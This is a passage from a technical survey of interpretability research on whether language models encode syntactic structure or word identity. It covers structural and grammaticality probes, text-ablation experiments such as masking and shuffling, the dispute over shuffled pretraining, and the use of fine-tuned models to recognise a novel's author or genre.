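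Chervenak, at the University of Maryland, used only real words. For each sentence, software made ten versions by replacing the content words with others of the same detailed grammatical category, then kept the version whose words were least associated with each other. For example, "The company is being acquired" became "The freezer is being adjourned". The structural probe's attachment score for BERT fell from 76.4% on the original sentences to 52.4% on 500 altered ones. Two people with experience of diagramming sentences checked 80 pairs of original and altered sentences and agreed that 68 had matching structures. On those 68 pairs, the score fell from 78.2% to 56.6%.

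Unfamiliar words cannot explain this fall, and ambiguity probably can't either. Chervenak kept only sentences for which a conventional parser found the original tree, so they contained enough information to recover it. The combinations of words were still unfamiliar to both BERT and the probe, though. In the sensible newspaper sentences used for training, association and grammar usually indicate the same links, so a probe that uses both will do better than one that uses grammar alone. The fall shows that this probe used more than grammar, but not how well a probe could do if its training included absurd sentences. It is also unclear how much of the surviving 52–57% reflects structure, because Chervenak did not report how well linking neighbouring words would have done on the same sentences.

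The probe's accuracy fell more on links between two content words than on links between a content word and a function word, as one would expect if word associations had been helping. But it also fell on links to determiners such as "a" and "the", although "a" has no special association with any noun. Many of the wrong links were to words close to the right one. In one sentence, the probe found roughly the right part of the sentence but linked the verb to "of" inside the subject phrase instead of to the phrase's main noun.

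In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) measured each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it after the preceding words. In ordinary text, surprisal made little difference to whether a probe found a word's links, which suggested to them that probes should cope fairly well with nonsense. This seems to conflict with Chervenak's conclusion, but the two results are compatible. In "The chef burned the soufflé", the last word is hard to predict but closely related in meaning to "chef" and "burned". Absurd sentences remove such relations as well as making the words improbable.

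### Which links a probe recovers

An average score can hide large differences in accuracy between easy and hard links. To find out what makes a link hard, Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences and tested probes on BERT, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", adverbs separate the subject from its verb. When the two were three words apart, the probes were already about 40 percentage points less accurate at linking them. Another noun between them also interfered with the correct link, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", where "cat" stands next to the verb. The probes also did badly on deeply nested clauses. On ordinary text, they were still far more accurate overall than methods that linked neighbouring words or used distances between the raw activations.

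In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained structural probes on five models and calculated a separate attachment score for each of 42 grammatical relations. BERT had the highest overall score, 81.5%, while GPT-J, which is about fifty times larger, scored 78.3%.

The probes were best at fixed phrases such as "as well as" and at passive auxiliaries, like "was" in "was eaten". They were worst at links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Frequency does not explain the difference. One evaluation set had 293 links of the "burned"–"forgot" type and 286 between a verb and a passive auxiliary, yet the probes scored far lower on the first type.

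Two properties of a relation predicted its score much better: how far apart the linked words usually are, and how diverse its heads are. Vigneaux and colleagues measured diversity with a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy}\, p(y)$$

$p(x)$ is the share of cases in which word $x$ is the head, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of the embeddings of $x$ and $y$, from 0 to 1. Ordinary entropy treats any two different words as equally distinct. This version takes their similarity into account, so a relation whose heads are all verbs of speaking, such as "said" and "told", scores as less diverse than one whose heads have little in common.

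For BERT, diversity and the average and spread of distance (both on a logarithmic scale) together explained 74% of the variation in scores between relations. Among relations with similar distances, scores were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional bit of diversity. The other four models showed the same pattern.

If activations encoded each relation in the same way whatever words it linked, the diversity of its heads should not matter. Vigneaux and colleagues therefore suggest that a model's ability to identify relations depends on particular words rather than on abstract syntax. A correlation across 42 relations is not enough to show this, because relations with diverse heads may be hard for other reasons. Coordination, for example, has diverse heads because it can join nouns, verbs or whole clauses, which also gives it many different structures. A better test would keep the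 relation the same and vary only its heads. The probe may also cause some of the difficulty, since it has to use one matrix for every word and every relation.

Vigneaux and colleagues also probed a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with their words in random order. Its attachment score never rose above 9.3%. Such a model can still learn which words tend to occur in the same sentence, so those associations alone are not enough to produce the trees. But besides removing grammar, scrambling leaves the model little reason to track word positions, and the relation between distance and accuracy also vanished. The comparison therefore shows that the trees depend on learning from ordered text, but not how far BERT's activations go beyond recording which words are close together. Fixed phrases were among the easiest links for BERT but among the hardest for the model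 trained on scrambled text, which fits Vigneaux and colleagues' suggestion that models recognise such phrases as familiar sequences.

Even a perfect attachment score would leave open whether the model uses the trees, which researchers have to test by ablation.

### Grammaticality and probability

Structural probes are trained on sentences in which grammar and meaning are correlated. A probe trained to distinguish grammatical sentences from corrupted copies can rely less on meaning, because the copies keep most of the same words.

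In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind to test whether models distinguish what is grammatical from what is merely likely. An ungrammatical sentence can be more likely than a grammatical one. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, and people are probably more likely to produce it than a long, grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. A language model learns to predict text, mistakes included, so the probability it gives a sentence is an unreliable guide to whether the sentence is grammatical.

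Researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and corrupted each in one of three ways: inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five adjacent tokens. For each of six models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, they trained a logistic regression probe to tell the originals from the corrupted copies using the last token's activation. They then tested the probes on collections of errors compiled by linguists and other researchers.

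One of these, BLiMP, consists of pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 84% of pairs, while sentence probability, adjusted for length, did so in 78%. The gap was wider on CoLA, which has single sentences instead of pairs, with an AUROC of about 0.81 for the probe and 0.69 for sentence probability.

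On pairs where both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", probability instead did better than the probe. The probe therefore probably does not just detect odd sentences. Its scores correlated only moderately with probability (0.23 to 0.47 on BLiMP and CoLA).

These probes were trained only on English, but they worked to some extent in other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, the English probe reached an AUROC of 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for probability, and ranked 75% of Chinese pairs correctly, compared with 62% for probability. It cannot have done so by recognising particular English words. However, it was slightly worse than probability at ranking Dutch pairs, and probes trained on other languages transferred less well.

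The training data do contain one lexical cue, because a random word in the middle of a sentence is often unrelated to its topic, as in "Analysts constructed agreed". The probe may therefore have learned partly to spot off-topic words. But in a sentence about cats, "itself" and "themselves" fit the topic equally well and differ only in whether they are grammatical. Success on such pairs is better evidence of grammatical information, although Wang and colleagues compared the probe with sentence probability and not with a word-count baseline.

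A yes-or-no judgement also gives much less detail than a tree. Rejecting "The cats licked itself" requires the information that "cats" is plural and "itself" singular, but it may not require an analysis of the whole sentence. The probe's accuracy relative to probability varied with the type of error. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe ranked 94% of subject–verb agreement pairs correctly, compared with 82% for probability. On ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader must supply, the probe ranked 78% correctly, compared with 86% for probability. The activations may therefore hold information about several separate kinds of error without a general representation of what makes a sentence grammatical.

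### The same word in different roles

Another way to keep a probe from relying on word identity is to test it on the same word in different grammatical roles. "Walk" is a noun in "a long walk" and a verb in "they walk home", so a probe that only identifies the word cannot distinguish the two uses.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, used words like this to divide activations into parts. They averaged the activations of each word $i$ in each class $c$, such as noun or verb, and split the average $M(i,c)$ into four terms:

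$$M(i,c) = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

The first term, $\mu$, is the average over all words and classes. The word term, $\alpha(i)$, is what a word adds in both of its uses, and the class term, $\beta(c)$, is what a class adds for all words. The interaction, $\gamma(i,c)$, is whatever is left, such as something specific to "walk" as a verb.

For example, suppose an activation were a single number that averaged 5 for "walk" as a noun and 9 as a verb, and 3 for "run" as a noun and 5 as a verb. The overall average is 5.5. "Walk" averages 7, so it adds 1.5, and verbs also average 7, so being a verb adds another 1.5. Adding both to the overall average predicts 8.5 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 9, so the interaction is the remaining 0.5. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the researchers split each one in this way.

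They applied the method to 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs and to 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. The table shows how much each part contributed at the last layer of six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 4–8% | 5–10% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

The word accounted for most of the variation in these averages. The averages leave out differences between uses of the same word in the same class, such as two uses of "walk" as a verb. These differences in context made up 56–72% of the variation between individual tokens. The parts of the variation due to class and to the interaction between word and class grew with depth. In the embeddings, before the model has taken in any context, the interaction was below 1%.

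Removing the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general left more than 99% of the word part intact. Some information about whether a word is a noun or a verb is therefore shared across many words and nearly separate from information about which word it is.

Houghton and colleagues then removed that common direction and trained a probe for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. The probes averaged 90% and 94% accuracy in the two models tested, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that told subject uses from object uses averaged 80% and 84%. The models therefore encode a word's class partly in a way that all words share and partly in a way that varies from word to word.

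Because each word had its own probe, the probe could not use the word's identity as a cue, but a trace of the previous word could still help it, as in conditional probing. The experiment also does not show whether the information left after removing the common direction would help classify a word the probe had never seen.

Part of the interaction can come from how a network computes, so it may not reflect anything special about English. Houghton and colleagues trained simple networks on an artificial language in which the effects of word and class simply added up. Some of these networks still showed a very small interaction, but those without nonlinear units did not.

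In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, the linear probes' accuracy on the dictionary form started at 80–100% and fell in deeper layers, while accuracy on inflection stayed near 90–100% throughout, with a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. This is weak evidence of a shift from words to grammar, because English often marks inflection on the word itself, as in "walked", and a probe can frequently identify it without any information about the rest of the sentence. There are also far more dictionary forms than inflections, which Li and Subramani acknowledge could account for part of the gap.

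### Paraphrases and lookalikes

Probe accuracy does not show how strongly a property shapes the activations as a whole, and this matters when software uses activations to judge how similar two sentences are. The comparison of paraphrases and distractors by Rizwan and colleagues tests how strongly shared words affect such judgements. One of their sets is:

- Original: "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake."
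- Paraphrase: "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon."
- Distractor: "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

They represented each sentence at layer $\ell$ either by the average of its tokens' activations or by the activation of its last token, and scaled the result to a standard length. The success rate is the share of sets in which the original and the paraphrase are the closest of the three possible pairs:

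$$SR_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(a,p,q) \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[ d_\ell(a,p) < \min\{ d_\ell(a,q),\, d_\ell(p,q) \} \right]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of sets, $a$ is the original, $p$ is the paraphrase and $q$ is the distractor. The distance between two sentences at layer $\ell$ is $d_\ell$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the distances were random, the success rate would be about one in three.

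The influence of shared words weakened with depth but never disappeared. Models with and without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, performed similarly up to about the middle of the network. After that, the tuned models improved faster. Models trained specifically to compare sentences had trouble when the distractor changed an attribute or relation, but almost never failed when it changed only a name.

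Using the last token alone generally did worse than averaging the activations, even though an average does not depend directly on word order and so might seem to favour the distractor. Failures were also most common around the middle layers, where Rizwan and colleagues' probes had the most trouble identifying individual words. Shared wording can evidently make two sentences' activations similar even where a linear probe struggles to tell which words the sentences contain.

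The effect extends to what models produce. Rizwan and colleagues edited a model's weights to change single facts, then tested it on unrelated questions whose answers should not have changed. The model's most likely next token changed for 57% of the questions that shared wording with the edited fact and 49% of those that did not.

Rizwan and colleagues attribute the failures to shared words, but in some sets the distractor also shares the original's structure. "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake" arranges its clauses, verbs and objects as the original does, while the paraphrase turns one of the clauses into a "while" phrase. A model that encoded structure perfectly and ignored the words might therefore place the distractor closer to the original than it places the paraphrase. The test separates meaning from form well, but separating words from structure would require some distractors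 that use the original's words in a different structure and others that keep the structure but use different words.

### Why structure and words are hard to separate

In "She ate the pizza with a fork", the last phrase belongs with "ate", but in "She ate the pizza with anchovies", it belongs with "pizza". The sentences are almost identical in form, and only the meaning of the last noun shows which structure is right. A model that kept its grammar entirely apart from its vocabulary would get more of these sentences wrong. A probe trained on ordinary text therefore does better if it uses the meaning of the words, so its doing so does not prove that the activations lack structure.

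Grammar itself depends on individual words. "Put" needs both an object and a place, while "sleep" needs neither. Learning this about "put" means learning about both the word and the structure of the sentences it appears in, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two a model has encoded.

The experiments consistently show that the activations hold more than a list of words. When Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used the perceptron probe on nonsense words, BERT stayed well ahead of the simple baselines. The grammaticality probes worked on kinds of error that were not in their training data, and Houghton and colleagues could tell noun from verb uses of the same word. The experiments also show that this further information depends at least partly on vocabulary.

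Houghton and colleagues' division suggests one reason why Vigneaux and colleagues found that a structural probe fits a relation less well when its heads have little in common. For nouns and verbs, the interaction was larger than the part that all words in a class share. If models encode the difference between a noun and a verb somewhat differently for each word, a probe with a single matrix should fit such relations less well. Nobody has yet shown that the interaction causes this pattern.

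Whether models encode structure or words is therefore partly a question of degree, which depends on how well what a probe learns from one set of words carries over to others. Researchers could measure this by training a probe on sentences with one vocabulary and testing it on the same structures with another, using real words in sensible combinations both times. Invented words or absurd sentences would then be unlikely to explain a fall in accuracy, and the size of the fall would show how closely the structure the probe found was tied to its training words.

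## What can be learned by removing words or word order from a text?

### One sentence, five ablations

Text ablation does not require access to a model's activations. If a model can still identify which novelist wrote a passage after every name is replaced with a blank, the names were not necessary. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because most ways of removing a cue also remove other information.

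The table shows what five common operations do to a made-up sentence in the style of a novel: "When Mrs. Harlow reached the inn, she gave the tired driver a coin, and he quietly led the horses away."

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Mask proper nouns | When Mrs. XX reached the inn, she gave the tired driver a coin, and he quietly led the horses away. |
| Mask function words | XX Mrs. Harlow reached XX inn, XX gave XX tired driver XX coin, XX XX quietly led XX horses away. |
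| Mask content words | When XX XX XX the XX, she XX the XX XX a XX, and he XX XX the XX XX. |
| Replace words with part-of-speech tags | Conj Name Name Verb Det Noun, Pron Verb Det Adj Noun Det Noun, Conj Pron Adv Verb Det Noun Adv. |
| Shuffle words | the coin, gave away. horses driver she Mrs. the reached a led and tired When he quietly inn, Harlow the |

None of these operations removes only words or only structure. Masking names comes closest, since it leaves the other words, the word order and the punctuation unchanged. Names mostly reflect a text's topic. Sundararajan and Woodard (2018), in *What represents "style" in authorship attribution?*, concluded that researchers should mask them completely when the test texts differ in topic or genre from the training texts.

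The version without function words still shows the subject matter, the order of events and the tense. The blanks also show where the missing words stood, so a model could guess that a determiner belongs between "reached" and "inn". Deleting the words without leaving blanks would hide their positions too. Either way, removing "she" also removes grammatical evidence that "gave" has a subject and that this subject is one person, probably Mrs. Harlow.

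Removing the content words preserves much of the syntax. A reader can still see a clause that opens with "When" and two more joined by "and", but cannot tell that the scene has horses in it. It also preserves a lexical cue, since a classifier can still count words like "she" and "the".

Replacing each word with its part-of-speech tag removes the words but keeps the order of their categories. Some information about vocabulary remains, because "Det" usually stands for "the" or "a", and "Conj" for one of a few dozen words. A classifier could also count the tags and ignore their order. It would then learn how often a writer uses adjectives, but not where the writer puts them.

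Shuffling keeps all the words, so a bag-of-words classifier gives the same answer. But shuffling breaks up phrases such as "tired driver" and removes the information about who gave the coin to whom. Some structure remains, because the commas are still attached to the words that ended clauses, and the words in "he quietly" are still together by chance. In a random order of $n$ words, each original pair of neighbours stays together in the same order with probability $1/n$, so on average just under one of the $n-1$ pairs survives.

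It also matters whether researchers shuffle words or tokens. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) shuffled tokens after their software had split "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf". The shuffling scattered these pieces across the sentence, which destroyed the word as well as the word order.

### More blanks, more damage

Masking the function words in the example hides eight words, while masking the name hides only one, so masking the function words will usually hurt performance more even if they are no more informative than other words. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, saw this effect when they tested how models recognise who wrote short passages from novels. They masked nine categories of common words, one category at a time. In their two best models, accuracy fell as the number of masked words rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9.

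Masking an equal number of randomly chosen words helps show whether common words are especially useful for identifying an author. When Hicke and Mimno did this, accuracy was about 8% lower for Llama 3 8B and 0.5% lower for Flan-T5 XL than when they masked common words. Common words therefore appear no more useful to these models than other words. Without this comparison, the drop in accuracy from masking common words would have seemed to support the old view that function words are the best guide to an author.

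Random masking is an imperfect control because eight words picked at random from the example would include about three function words. Masking eight of the twelve content words instead would give a sharper contrast. Even then, rare words are often split into several tokens, so masking the same number of words can remove different numbers of tokens.

### Reliance or disruption?

A model trained on normal text has probably seen very little text like the last row of the table. If its accuracy falls on shuffled text, it may have relied on word order, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted processing that did not depend on order. Researchers can reduce this disruption by training a new model on text with the same ablation, so that the input is familiar.

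O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, tried both approaches. They trained small models with the GPT-2 design on about 100 million words of Wikipedia to predict the next token. Each model saw 512 tokens of earlier text, which the researchers had altered in some way, followed by up to 512 tokens of normal text. They compared its loss $L$, which is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability, with that of one model that saw the earlier text intact and another that did not see it at all:

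$$A = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

If the loss were 4.00 with no earlier text, 3.90 with all of it and 3.92 with an ablated version, $A$ would be 20%, meaning that the ablation removed a fifth of the reduction in loss that the earlier text provides. The table gives results for tokens soon after the altered text and for tokens further on.

| Change to the earlier text | First 256 tokens | Next 256 tokens |
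|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute older text from the same article | 55% | 69% |

Deleting everything except nouns removed only 20% of the usable information in the first 256 tokens, and keeping verbs as well reduced the loss to 13%. In the next 256 tokens, models given only content words did better than models given the full text, probably because they overfitted less.

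When the researchers instead trained a model on intact text and deleted words only at test time, its predictions became much worse. A model could do without most of what the deleted words contributed, so most of the damage came from giving the model text unlike its training text. Shuffling words within small groups gave similar results under both approaches. These experiments did not test grammar within a sentence, because the words just before the predicted token were nearly always intact.

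Test-time ablation measures how much a particular model's performance drops when a cue is removed, but the drop can be inflated if the altered text also disrupts the model in other ways. Retraining without the cue measures how well a model can do with the cues that remain. A good score after retraining without word order does not show that the original model ignored order, because a model that relied heavily on order might have learned to use other cues in its absence.

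A less disruptive test is to rearrange a sentence while keeping it grammatical. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured agreement among 16 models on which sentences have similar activations. Agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It fell only to 0.44 when one model in each pair received paraphrases, but to 0.22 when one received the same words in scrambled order. In the first layer, scrambling made little difference.

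Yet reversing who did what, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", barely changed the agreement. The comparison is loose because the scrambled sentences were different ones, but it suggests that scrambling does damage more by breaking up phrases or producing text unlike anything the models normally process than by obscuring who did what to whom.

### When one cue can replace another

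Ablation can also make a cue look less important than it is. Suppose a novelist uses both "upon" and semicolons unusually often, and a model recognises 90% of the novelist's passages. Replacing "upon" lowers this to 88%, and removing the semicolons lowers it to 87%, so neither cue seems to matter much. But if removing both lowers it to 55%, the model was using both cues, and either one was nearly enough to recognise the passages that depended on them.

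Removing cues one at a time can miss a pair that substitute for each other, so researchers also need to remove cues together. Hicke and Mimno tested changes to capitals, punctuation, common words, names and word order, both separately and together. Five changes can be combined in 32 ways, counting the intact text, and the number doubles with each further change. Few studies test every combination, so most can still miss such pairs.

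Word order is often redundant. For example, most people would guess the original sentence from the words "burned", "chef", "soufflé", "the" and "the". *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tested this on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The paper reports that shuffling the input lowered accuracy on nearly all of the tasks, but that the loss was small or absent when a language model first guessed the most likely order, so the original order added little to what the words already implied.

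A model can perform well on shuffled text without restoring the original order. A scrambled sentence may have several valid orders, so *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) used fixed expressions that have only one. Language models often explained what a scrambled expression meant but failed to put it back in order. They may have recognised the expression from its parts alone.

### Reading a shuffled score against a bag of words

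Suppose a model identifies authors with 80% accuracy on normal passages and 60% on shuffled ones. If a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, scores 65% on the same passages, the words alone are enough for at least 65% accuracy. At least five points of the model's 20-point drop must then come from its failure to use words that were still there, rather than from the loss of information in their order.

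A different bag-of-words score would change the conclusion. If the bag of words scored 50%, the model would be using more than word counts when given shuffled text, perhaps by recognising synonyms or working out part of the order. If it scored 80%, there would be no reason to think the task needs word order, however much shuffling lowered the model's score.

Shuffling the words in passages lowered Flan-T5 XL's accuracy at identifying both authors and genres below that of a bag-of-words classifier. Hicke and Mimno take this as evidence that the model relies heavily on word order. It probably does rely on word order to some extent, but the result also suggests that shuffling disrupted its use of the words themselves, since the shuffled passages still contained every word that the simpler classifier used.

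### The dispute over shuffled pretraining

The best-known experiment of this kind removed word order before the model was trained. BERT and similar models learn by filling in hidden words. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) suspected that this training helps with later tasks mostly because it teaches the models which words occur together. Many people had believed that it helped by teaching them grammar.

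Sinha et al. (2021) trained several copies of RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia. One copy was trained on normal text, one on sentences in which every word had been moved, and others on shuffled sentences that kept runs of two, three or four words together. Another was trained on words drawn at random from the whole collection, so it could not learn which words occur in the same sentence. The last was trained on normal sentences but without position codes, the numbers that mark each token's position, so it could not distinguish one word order from another.

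The researchers then trained each copy further on particular tasks, using examples with normal word order. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, the inference task HANS is based on, and on PAWS, where the task is to judge whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. The last column gives accuracy on a grammar test without further training. The model chooses between a singular and a plural verb when another noun stands between the verb and its subject, so guessing would give 50%.

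| Pretraining | MNLI | PAWS | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1% | 94.5% | 91.2% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 82.6% | 89.7% | 59.0% |
| Random words | 71.9% | 58.6% | 65.4% |
| No position codes | 63.4% | 57.2% | not reported |

On tasks scored by accuracy, the model pretrained on shuffled text scored only 3.3 points lower on average than the one pretrained on normal text. Keeping runs of four words together cut the gap to 1.3 points. Sinha and colleagues concluded that knowledge of which words occur together largely explains the success of pretraining.

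The shuffled model could still have learned about word order from the normal examples in its later training. To check, the researchers shuffled those examples too and tested the model on normal text. Accuracy fell only slightly on two tasks, including spotting duplicate questions, but it fell noticeably on the rest, and PAWS was among the worst affected. Word order was therefore useful for most of the tasks, and a model could learn enough about it after pretraining.

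The verb test shows what the shuffled model lacked, but a probe trained to parse sentences mostly failed to detect this. On newspaper text, a neural-network probe identified 87% of grammatical links from the normal model's activations, 79% from the shuffled model's, and 80% from those of the model trained on random words. That last model was never trained on a real sentence, so the probe must have learned much of the parsing itself. Vigneaux and colleagues, who used the simpler structural probe, could reproduce none of their results on the shuffled model.

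Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled text still contained traces of the original order. They identified three:

- Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the software split them into tokens. The pieces of a long word therefore stayed together in the right order, which gave the model a reason to learn what "next to" means.
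- Some neighbouring words stay together by chance. Since just under one pair survives per sentence on average, that is about 20% of the pairs in a five-word sentence but only 5% in a twenty-word one.
- Some words are more common in short sentences, as "thank" is in "thank you". Sentence length is thus a weak clue to which words stand near the beginning or end.

To test the first and third explanations, they trained much smaller models and compared the learned position codes. Shuffling before the split left a clearer trace of order than shuffling after it. The trace disappeared when they drew words at random without regard to sentence length, but some of it came back when they used different word lists for short and long sentences.

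They also trained a probe on the full-size models to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the shuffled one and 50% for the one without position codes. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model receives a position code with every token, so the probe may only be reading back part of the input. An untrained network with position codes would have been a useful control.

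The reply's results on harder tasks are more persuasive. On two of them, the shuffled model was only 1.75 points worse on average than the normal one, much as before. On six others, the average gap was 8.1 points, even though both models had again been trained further on normal text. One of the six, WinoGrande, uses sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where a model has to work out who "he" is. Both names fit the topic equally well, so word associations help little. The normal model scored 62.9% and the shuffled one 55.7%. Guessing gives 50%, so shuffling removed more than half of the normal model's advantage over chance.

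The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A model pretrained on badly scrambled text can do well on many benchmarks, but it does clearly worse on tasks that depend on who did what. It is unclear how much the traces of word order contributed to the high scores. Ravishankar and colleagues showed that these traces exist, but they did not pretrain a full-size model without them and rerun the benchmarks. Sinha and colleagues did rule out one other way the model could have recovered word order. They had originally rearranged all sentences of the same length in the same way, which a model might have learned to undo, but using a different order for each sentence made little difference on most tasks.

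Later studies removed the first trace by shuffling tokens rather than words, but they used a different measure. Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on shuffled text and recorded their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Perplexity was highest when every sentence was shuffled into a new random order, and next highest when all sentences of the same length were shuffled in the same way.

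Only the second result is clearly a failure of the model. Random shuffling makes the text itself harder to predict. A sentence of ten different tokens has $10!$ possible orders, so even a perfect predictor could need up to $\log_2 10! \approx 21.8$ extra bits, or about 2.2 per token. A fixed rearrangement adds no such uncertainty, because anyone who knows the rule can reverse it.

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer and larger models. The table shows how much each kind of shuffling raised perplexity compared with normal text.

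| Model | New order for each sentence | Same order for each length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 83.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88.2% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 33.6% | 21.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.3% | 17.0% |

The larger models coped better than the smaller ones with fixed rearrangements but not with random ones. Jia and colleagues attribute this to larger models relying more on meaning, which random shuffling destroys. However, the unpredictability of random order would produce the same pattern even if larger models did not rely more on meaning. The Llama and Qwen models had also learned from enormous amounts of normal text before they saw any shuffled sentences, so they can't be used to test what a model can learn without word order. That test would require pretraining a modern model only on text with shuffled tokens, then evaluating it on tasks like WinoGrande.

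## What do language models use to recognise an author or a genre?

### Naming a novelist from one sentence

Mosteller and Wallace counted words across whole essays, whereas Hicke and Mimno gave their models single sentences of 20 to 50 words, most of which would not contain "upon". The sentences came from 81 novels written between 1839 and 1937, three each by 27 authors, including Charlotte Brontë, Charles Dickens and Virginia Woolf. Hicke and Mimno also tested genre recognition, using six novels each of fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction, all 30 by different authors.

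A model can learn to recognise a novel by its characters and setting without learning anything about its author's style. Hicke and Mimno therefore withheld one novel per author and one per genre from training. In the author task, the models trained on 540 sentences from each of the other 54 novels. The test used 101 new sentences from every novel, so 2,727 came from the 27 withheld ones. The genre task was much smaller, with 300 test sentences from five withheld novels.

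They fine-tuned (trained further) Llama 3 8B and four sizes of Flan-T5, a model family Google released in 2022, to name a sentence's author or genre. They also trained two classifiers on word counts. One was a support vector machine, which finds the weighted sums of the counts that best separate the classes. The other was cosine delta, an established method in authorship studies that compares how far texts depart from the average frequency of each word.

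Every method beat guessing on both tasks. The two largest models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, did best, naming the right author for more than half of test sentences and the right genre for more than 70%. On novels withheld from training, they scored roughly 24% for authors and 50% for genres, about 6.5 and 2.5 times chance. So a single sentence often contains evidence of who wrote it, and some of that evidence carries over to the author's other novels. The lower scores on withheld novels show that much of what the models learned applied only to the novels they had trained on.

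Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so these scores measure what a model can learn from thousands of labelled sentences. They do not show that an author's identity could be decoded from the model's activations before fine-tuning.

### Memory as a rival explanation

A novel withheld from fine-tuning may still have been in the model's original training text. These novels are old and mostly free online, so Llama 3's training text probably included many of them. A model that has learned that Mrs. Sowerberry is a character in *Oliver Twist* can attribute a sentence about her to Dickens without any information about his style.

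To check for this, Hicke and Mimno asked the two largest models, before any fine-tuning, to name each sentence's author. They told the models that the passage was in their training data, gave one example each from Jane Austen and Louisa May Alcott, and required a guess. Llama identified the right author for 33% of the sentences in the author task and 42% in the genre task. Flan-T5 XL did so for one of 8,181 sentences in the author task and four of 1,800 in the genre task.

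Llama did best on famous authors, and its accuracy correlated with the length of an author's Wikipedia page (0.65). It recognised 88% of the sentences by Dickens but only 1.3% of those by Marie Corelli, a bestseller in her day who has few readers now. After fine-tuning, it recognised 62% of Corelli's sentences and only 44% of Dickens's. The fine-tuned model got 134 Dickens sentences right, and the original model had also got 133 of those right. Hicke and Mimno suggest that fine-tuning erased some of what Llama had memorised, and that it may still have relied on the rest for famous authors.

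Across all the authors, the original model had already recognised 43% of the sentences that the fine-tuned one got right. The fine-tuned model also scored lower on withheld novels (about 24%) than the original model did on all the novels (33%). Those two scores cover different sets of sentences, and Hicke and Mimno report that fine-tuning improved accuracy on the withheld novels by 13%. Still, memory could account for much of Llama's success there.

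A model may answer the prompt correctly without having memorised the passage. Hicke and Mimno assume that an untuned model is unlikely to have a profile of each author's style, but this is doubtful for an author as widely imitated as Dickens. The names in a sentence may also be enough for the model to identify the author. Repeating the test with the names masked would help separate memory of characters from memory of passages, but the model could still recognise the author's style.

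The evidence that Flan-T5 XL had memorised almost nothing is weaker than the evidence about Llama. Flan-T5 XL gave one correct answer in the author task, whereas always answering "Charles Dickens" would have given 303, which suggests that the model could not handle the prompt at all. The examples in the prompt named Austen and Alcott, who are not among the 27 authors, so copying a name from them would always have been wrong. On a similar prompt that listed the five genres, the same model chose correctly 44% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. A prompt that listed the 27 authors would have tested its memory more fairly. Hicke and Mimno conclude that Flan-T5 XL learned the authors' styles during fine-tuning, which may be right, but a model can have information that one prompt fails to elicit.

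### Names, punctuation and common words

Hicke and Mimno then altered the test sentences from the withheld novels. They had fine-tuned the models only on intact text, so any loss of accuracy may come partly from the unfamiliar input.

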